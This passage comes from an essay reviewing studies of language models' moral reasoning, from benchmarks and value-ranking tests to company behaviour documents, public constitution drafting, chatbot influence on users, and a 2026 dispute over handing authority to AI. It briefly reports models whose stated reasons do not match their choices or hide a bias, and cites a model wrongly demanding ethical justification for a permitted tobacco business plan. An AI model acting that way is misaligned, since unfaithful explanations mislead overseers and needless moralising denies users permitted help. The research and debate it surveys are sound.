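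By July 2026, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026). They gave 1,000 cases to eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked them to list the morally relevant features of each case. Then they asked again after adding irrelevant details, one of Shaw's stories or an unrelated chat history. Software scored how similar in meaning the two lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with a floor of 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from two unrelated cases. The added material often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not their general content.

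The result is encouraging, and the test can detect failure, since a very small model scored at or below the floor in several conditions. But the floor is low, and an average can hide the one omission that matters. If nine features in a list of ten match at 0.85, and the best match for the tenth, for example that the patient never consented, is only 0.60, the list still scores 0.825. The researchers also point out that a model giving the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable.

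The two Kilov studies disagree partly because the second used models that were about a year newer and ran with their reasoning effort set to "high". Shaw's results also suggest that larger models are harder to distract. But the scoring changed too, from whether a model did better than a person in 2025 to only whether it agreed with itself in 2026. These results therefore don't show whether GPT-5.4 would outperform the people who did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

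### Marking the argument instead of the verdict

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) marked models on their reasoning, since many dilemmas have more than one defensible answer. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas and weighted each criterion from −3 to +3. A criterion might require an answer to mention a certain person's interests or to avoid recommending something illegal. Another model, GPT-oss-120b, did the marking. The main results concern the models' "thinking traces", the working they produce before the final answer, though only a summary was available for some commercial models.

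On average, the 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only about half of those about identifying considerations, arguing clearly and giving useful help. They did worst at integrating conflicting considerations, averaging 48%. (Chiu and colleagues give 41.5% in their text, and MINT Lab's overview repeats it, but the scores they list for individual models average 47.9%.) Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did not point out that relying on an AI chess tutor might weaken students' independent thinking and so hurt their tournament results, but GPT-5-mini did. Skill in mathematics, coding or general reasoning did not predict a model's score.

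Experts also scored low. Philosophers who wrote their own high-quality answers to 30 of the dilemmas averaged 53 out of 100, and others who argued well for the opposite conclusions averaged 55. A model that satisfied half the criteria was therefore not obviously reasoning worse than an expert.

In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar argued that the marking was to blame for the models' low scores. The models' essays had been marked against checklists written by philosophers, and nobody, they wrote, puts every relevant consideration into one essay. So they asked models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' checklists these covered.

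| Model | Covered by its essay | Covered by its checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models' checklists also had more than twice as many points of their own as the philosophers' lists. A large share of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting steps to take. But the philosophers had slightly more points of their own on consequences, harm and benefit.

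The two small models in the last two rows of the table could list nearly as many considerations as the best models, but their essays were much weaker. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, is also the model that Shaw's stories swayed so easily. Many language models evidently know which considerations usually matter, but this does not guarantee steady judgement.

Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's instructions by combining two requirements or by requiring a point to be made in one particular way. GPT-5.4 reworded 44% of them to be more general, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Strict marking therefore explains much of the original gap. The age of the models explains little of it, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 70 and 73 before the rewording.

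However, models reworded the criteria and a model marked the answers, so a shared bias could have raised every score. The easier version also barely separates strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Zhu and Lazar accept that checklists of this kind cannot show whether a recommendation follows from the argument for it.

### Do the stated reasons decide the answer?

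In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for a mismatch between models' stated reasoning and their choices. They gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. In the best-known dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that would save his dying wife but that he cannot afford. Other models sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through social rules, to universal principles.

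The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for human adults. The models' reasons mostly matched their choices, but GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B often gave higher-stage justifications for choices that the researchers linked to lower stages. This mismatch was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B, both of which had extra training in reasoning. Kasat and colleagues call the general pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned to sound like mature moral thinkers without being mature moral thinkers.

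That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and a person at almost any stage could decide that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't, so a choice by itself probably has no stage. Kasat and colleagues also concede that training rewards language that earns a high stage, which makes the scores hard to interpret. All six dilemmas are famous, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle new cases.

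Reading language models' explanations more closely would not show whether their verdicts rest on moral considerations. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning can justify a biased answer without mentioning the bias. Researchers can trace some causes inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that moral considerations determine a verdict.

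Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) examined only models' choices, not their explanations, in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They argued that anyone who weighs moral wrongs against one another should at least rank them consistently. If disloyalty is worse than disrespect, and disrespect is worse than unfairness, then disloyalty must be worse than unfairness. They asked GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs came in six levels of severity, and every pair appeared in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all.

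In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking in the weak sense that the model favoured the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time in every pair. At a threshold of nine times out of ten, only eight sets did, six of them GPT-5.2's. Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm dropped from the worst of seven wrongs to the second least bad.

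Averaging each model's 12 sets hid all this. For four of the five models, the averages gave very similar rankings, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people rank them. These averages matched none of the individual sets. Many earlier studies reported only averages, so some of the apparent agreement between models and people may come from averaging.

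The instability may not apply to models as people normally use them, because Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and recorded the probabilities for the first word of each answer. People are also sensitive to the order of options, but order should make no difference. A product that answers without reasoning first could have the same weakness.

### What remains to be measured

Language models have solved one part of the generalisation problem, getting an ordinary situation into the program. They have also gone a long way towards solving a second part, identifying the relevant moral considerations. Given a written case, they can list most of the considerations that a philosopher would, and the leading models of early 2026 listed much the same ones when the case included irrelevant text. The philosopher Seth Lazar co-wrote both the July study and the reply to MoReBench, so the evidence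 for this second part is less independent than it looks. However, he also co-wrote the more pessimistic experiments of 2025, so he is unlikely to have been committed to a favourable answer.

It is much less clear whether a model would notice a moral problem that nobody had asked it about. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers, from 2020 to mid-2025, that tested the ethics of language models. Only one gave the models anything like a raw stream of information. In the others, the researchers had already selected the relevant facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work and then testing the model on the last 1%. Three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. None of the 69 tested whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that had produced its verdict.

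They also doubt that models should aim to match a crowd's answers, the standard used in three-quarters of the papers. They would judge a model as people judge one another, by whether its verdicts are reasonable, its reasons adequate, its treatment of similar cases consistent and its mistakes understandable. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) adds that existing tests show what models seem to value but not whether they can work out what those values require in a particular case.

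The newest models in the tests described here were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later models may do better on all of these tests. A harder test would resemble everyday work. For example, an AI agent sorting messages for a care home might find, among the menus and laundry bills, a note saying that a resident has stopped taking her pills because her son told her to. Without being asked a moral question, the agent would have to realise that the son may be pressuring her, find out more if it could, and tell somebody.

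## How do language models enter moral decisions, and what does the record predict?

Language models have entered moral decisions mostly as general products that people also ask about right and wrong. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails can ask it, "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" If it answers, it has given a moral verdict, just as MedEthEx did. A hospital would have had to adopt MedEthEx, and the American lung formula needed a committee, public comment and a board vote, but anyone who already uses a chatbot can simply ask it. Similarly, a care home that used an AI agent to sort its messages would probably not think of it as a moral decision model, and nobody would have to approve it as one.

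### How often people ask

The question about the boundary is an example from *LLMs as Oracles*, in which Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how people use chatbots for personal questions that have no agreed answer. They distinguished requests for a verdict ("Was my manager unfair to criticize me?"), which they called "oracle" use, from requests for help in reaching one ("What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?"). They used another language model to sort the messages.

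The researchers' largest public dataset had 60,376 messages to ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and a smaller one dated from 2026. Personal questions made up 18% of the first and 38% of the second. The researchers had already removed conversations with no personal element, so the 18% is not a share of all use, and it includes requests for help with writing and planning. When people wanted a judgement about what was appropriate or justified, over 90% of their requests in each dataset were for the verdict itself.

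Cheng and colleagues also used software to analyse the chat histories of 52 American volunteers, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose steadily. The significant increases were in requests for the chatbot to make a decision or interpret somebody's behaviour, so the study is better evidence of growing reliance in general than of growing demand for moral verdicts. The volunteers were also unusual, because only people who regularly used chatbots for personal matters could take part.

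Participants ranked asking for different perspectives on a moral question second among their uses, but it came second to last in their chat histories. Surveys that ask people how they use chatbots for moral advice may therefore be misleading.

Other figures suggest a large demand without measuring it directly. OpenAI counts about 70 million enquiries about religion a week, according to Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026), though some of these must be factual questions. In *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI* (2026), the psychologist David DeSteno reports that religious people are more likely than others to see chatbots as moral authorities and to ask them for moral guidance, a finding he attributes to studies led by two collaborators. In a British poll described in Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for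 personal advice among many users*, more than half of the adults who had asked an AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family.

This is hard to reconcile with Bigman and Gray's finding that people dislike machines making moral decisions. The difference is partly that a chatbot only advises, which their participants minded less. Familiarity may matter too. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that people who at first resisted taking advice from a chatbot became more accepting after seeing how good its reasoning was. In a 2023 experiment, people who did not know who had written the advice preferred ChatGPT's to that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The Ethicist, 59.6% of the time. Appiah attributed this preference to the chatbot's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average".

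There is much less evidence about institutions. Cheng and colleagues' data do not separate out doctors or ethics committees, and there is no known case of a hospital letting a language model rank patients for scarce treatment. The personalised patient preference predictor, which would use a language model, is still being tested. A doctor can put a hard case to a chatbot without telling anyone, and usage data like Cheng and colleagues' would not reveal it.

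### Where a chatbot's values come from

A language model first learns moral ideas from the text it is trained on. Developers then usually train it on human feedback, and the standard method resembles the one used in the kidney surveys. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to score answers by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these choices. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

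As in the kidney surveys, the scores measure how consistently raters prefer one answer, not how strongly. Training that rewards the higher score can also turn a preference shared by 73% of raters into an answer the model gives nearly every time. This may partly explain why GPT-4's answers exaggerated majority opinion on the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

Raters need instructions, though, and developers want models to behave predictably in cases no rater has seen. So companies have written long documents about how their models should behave, and they also train the models to follow these documents.

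### Two companies' documents

OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group from several departments approves the final text. The company also collects public comments and credits them with many changes.

The Spec deals with moral disagreement mainly through a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developers who build products on the model, then the user's. A few rules are fixed, such as the ban on helping somebody make a bomb. Most of the rest are defaults that users can change. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one, and OpenAI's example of a wrong answer begins by asking the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI does not want models to decide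 which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

That is a reasonable way to treat disagreement over how someone should run her own life. It is less neutral in the tobacco example, where much of the harm would fall on customers, who have no place in the chain of command. OpenAI's fixed rules protect third parties from the worst harms, but OpenAI has to decide which harms count as the worst, so it still decides some moral questions itself.

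OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and it now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The division of authority is unchanged. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

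The new text also covers cases where a model predicts that a user may regret a decision, such as sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage and welcomes a new section requiring models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. If he is right, the Spec has the same gap as GenEth's six driving cases, which left out situations where its conditions conflicted.

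Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published its first constitution in 2023 as a list of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service (Fortune, 2026). The January 2026 version is closer to an essay on character. Anthropic's staff wrote it, with the philosopher Amanda Askell as the main author. Anthropic wrote the constitution chiefly for Claude, whereas OpenAI wrote the Spec chiefly for people to read and debate.

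Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including where people disagree or the right answer is uncertain. Its constitution does not commit Claude to any one ethical theory. The company instead asks for "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" (quoted in rickmossart's *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*). It hopes that people from many ethical traditions would recognise Claude's conduct as sensible. This standard is more demanding than OpenAI's chain of command, and it is harder for outsiders to check because people from different traditions may disagree about what is sensible in a hard case.

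The companies are closer together on oversight. Anthropic gives safety, which includes not undermining human oversight, priority over Claude's other ethical commitments. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes the company's reason, which is the worry that "our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail". OpenAI has a similar worry about training, which it says can lead a model to give the right answers for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. Both companies therefore allow that they may have produced moral performance without moral competence. Both also accept that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

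### Asking the public to write a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting members of the public draft the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the experiment. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes.

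Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. The researchers kept statements that had broad support in both groups, merged the duplicates and turned the result into a constitution. About half of its ideas also appeared in the one Anthropic's staff had written. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did about as well as the other on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness.

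Requiring support from both groups protects a minority better than averaging does, because a large majority can't outvote it. But it also leaves the most disputed questions out of the constitution. Participants disagreed, for example, about whether a chatbot should put the common good before individual rights, so their constitution gave the model no guidance on that. The method is useful for finding common ground, but it leaves the hard part of aggregation, resolving disagreements, to whoever trains the model.

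The experiment had a small direct effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited the project for it. It did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole, and employees wrote the 2026 version. OpenAI also gathers opinions from the public, through its collective alignment programme, but decides for itself what to do with them. The committee that designed the lung formula likewise consulted patients and decided how to use their views, but federal law had given the committee's network the job of deciding.

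### Do users absorb the model's morality?

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that chatbots influence their users' values as well as reflect them, which makes it matter more who wrote these documents. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged them all once more without help.

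The researchers separately measured people's inclinations to judge by outcomes and by rules. In half of the standard dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the best overall result, and in the other half it would not. The outcome-based score U is the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the second half, minus the share they reject in the first. The rule-based score D is the share they reject in the first half, divided by 1 − U. Someone who rejects 90% of the harmful acts in the second half and 60% in the first has U = 0.3 and D = 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86. Unlike a simple count of answers, the separate scores show whether a person has come to care more about results or only less about rules.

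The groups started out almost the same. Each then moved in the direction of its own chatbot:

| Gap between the two groups, in standard deviations | Straight after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based score | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Outcome-based score | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These are large effects for conversations that averaged about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. The gap in the rule-based score later shrank by about two-fifths, which seems like more than the slight decline Lyu and colleagues describe. Random fluctuation can't explain the result, since it would not push the groups in opposite directions. Memory might explain some of it, because participants faced the same dilemmas they had discussed.

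In a second study, 274 Americans had discussions with the chatbots and then rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not mentioned, including compulsory vaccination, legal euthanasia and restrictions on gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the rule-based chatbot, by strengthening people's rule-based inclination, made them less willing to vote for each of the 11. They suggest that people who focus on rules avoid endorsing a change that might be wrong. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect on any policy. These estimates cover only the influence that passed through the measured inclinations, and they assume that the inclinations shaped the policy views, so they are weaker evidence than the direct comparisons in the first study.

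Lyu and colleagues designed their chatbots to be one-sided, but most commercial chatbots are not, so the experiment shows what a consistent slant could do, not what ChatGPT or Claude is doing now. It also suggests a problem with basing a model's values on public opinion. If people have spent years discussing moral questions with chatbots, a survey of their views will partly measure the values that developers put into earlier models.

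### The dispute of November 2026

The question of how much authority AI should have became a public dispute on 25 November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument for this is that once an AI is demonstrably better at curing disease or preventing disasters, people will die if humans refuse to let it decide. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they decided less well.

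Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither man named Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports Amodei's view that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that society should not trade legitimacy for efficiency. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits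 Times, 2026) notes that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

All three executives now say publicly that people should stay in control, so the disagreement is mostly about where a task ends and governing begins. That boundary is hard to settle. A driverless car completes a task, but its software also divides risk between passengers and cyclists. A program that ranks patients for lung transplants could also be described as completing a task. In both cases, a legislature or an authorised board had set limits on the moral part of the task.

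### Is the record any guide?

Someone could reasonably object that we can learn nothing about language models from the history of care robots and kidney weights. The earlier programs were mostly narrow prototypes, whereas language models are general, cheap, and already in people's hands. Anyone who predicted from the 48 machines in the 2020 survey that hardly anybody would take moral advice from a computer would have been badly wrong.

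The objection succeeds against that kind of forecast, because the proportion of past models that reached practice is almost no guide to a product with over a billion users. It has less force against the explanations for the earlier failures, because several of these concern people and institutions, which have changed less than the software. Whether the ranking came from a points table or a chatbot, a patient who loses a place on a waiting list will want to know who decided and by what right. The low price of chatbots may even make this problem worse, because without a purchase or installation, no board has to consider whether to allow the system.

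The five explanations therefore lead to different predictions, and each could turn out to be false.

| Explanation | Earlier pattern | Prediction for language models | Evidence so far | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | People's answers were least stable in close cases | Models fitted to one person's values will be least reliable in the cases she finds hardest | Little direct testing; people misjudge even how they use chatbots | A model predicts the answers people stand by after reflection equally well in close and easy cases |
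| Aggregation | Committees settled disagreements by discussion, without a formula | Companies will consult the public but keep the final decision on disputed values | Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this | A leading developer lets a published voting rule decide disputed parts of its document |
| Legitimacy | The organ formulas in routine use came from a body with a legal mandate | Personal advice will spread freely, but binding decisions about other people will wait for authorisation | Advice is common; no language model is known to rank patients for scarce treatment | Institutions routinely let models make such decisions without a mandate or published criteria, and those affected accept it |
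| Demand | Separate moral advisers found no regular users | People will get moral advice from general products, and specialised advisers will stay rare | Chatbot users ask for verdicts alongside everything else | A stand-alone moral adviser gains a large and lasting following |
| Generalisation | Programs failed in cases nobody had planned for | Models will handle cases described to them better than problems nobody has pointed out | They list moral considerations well; researchers have rarely tested whether they notice problems unprompted | Models doing ordinary work notice such problems as reliably as experienced staff |

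Some of these predictions deserve less credit than others. The one about demand fits what had already happened by 2026, so its success so far is unimpressive. The one about aggregation is also fairly safe, because companies rarely give up control of their products voluntarily.

The prediction about legitimacy is riskier, and it is the hardest to check. A hospital might never authorise a language model to choose between patients, but its doctors might ask one privately and usually follow its answer. The official record would then show a human decision in every case. To detect this, researchers would need the doctors' chat histories as well as the hospital's policies, and would have to compare the model's recommendations with the doctors' decisions.
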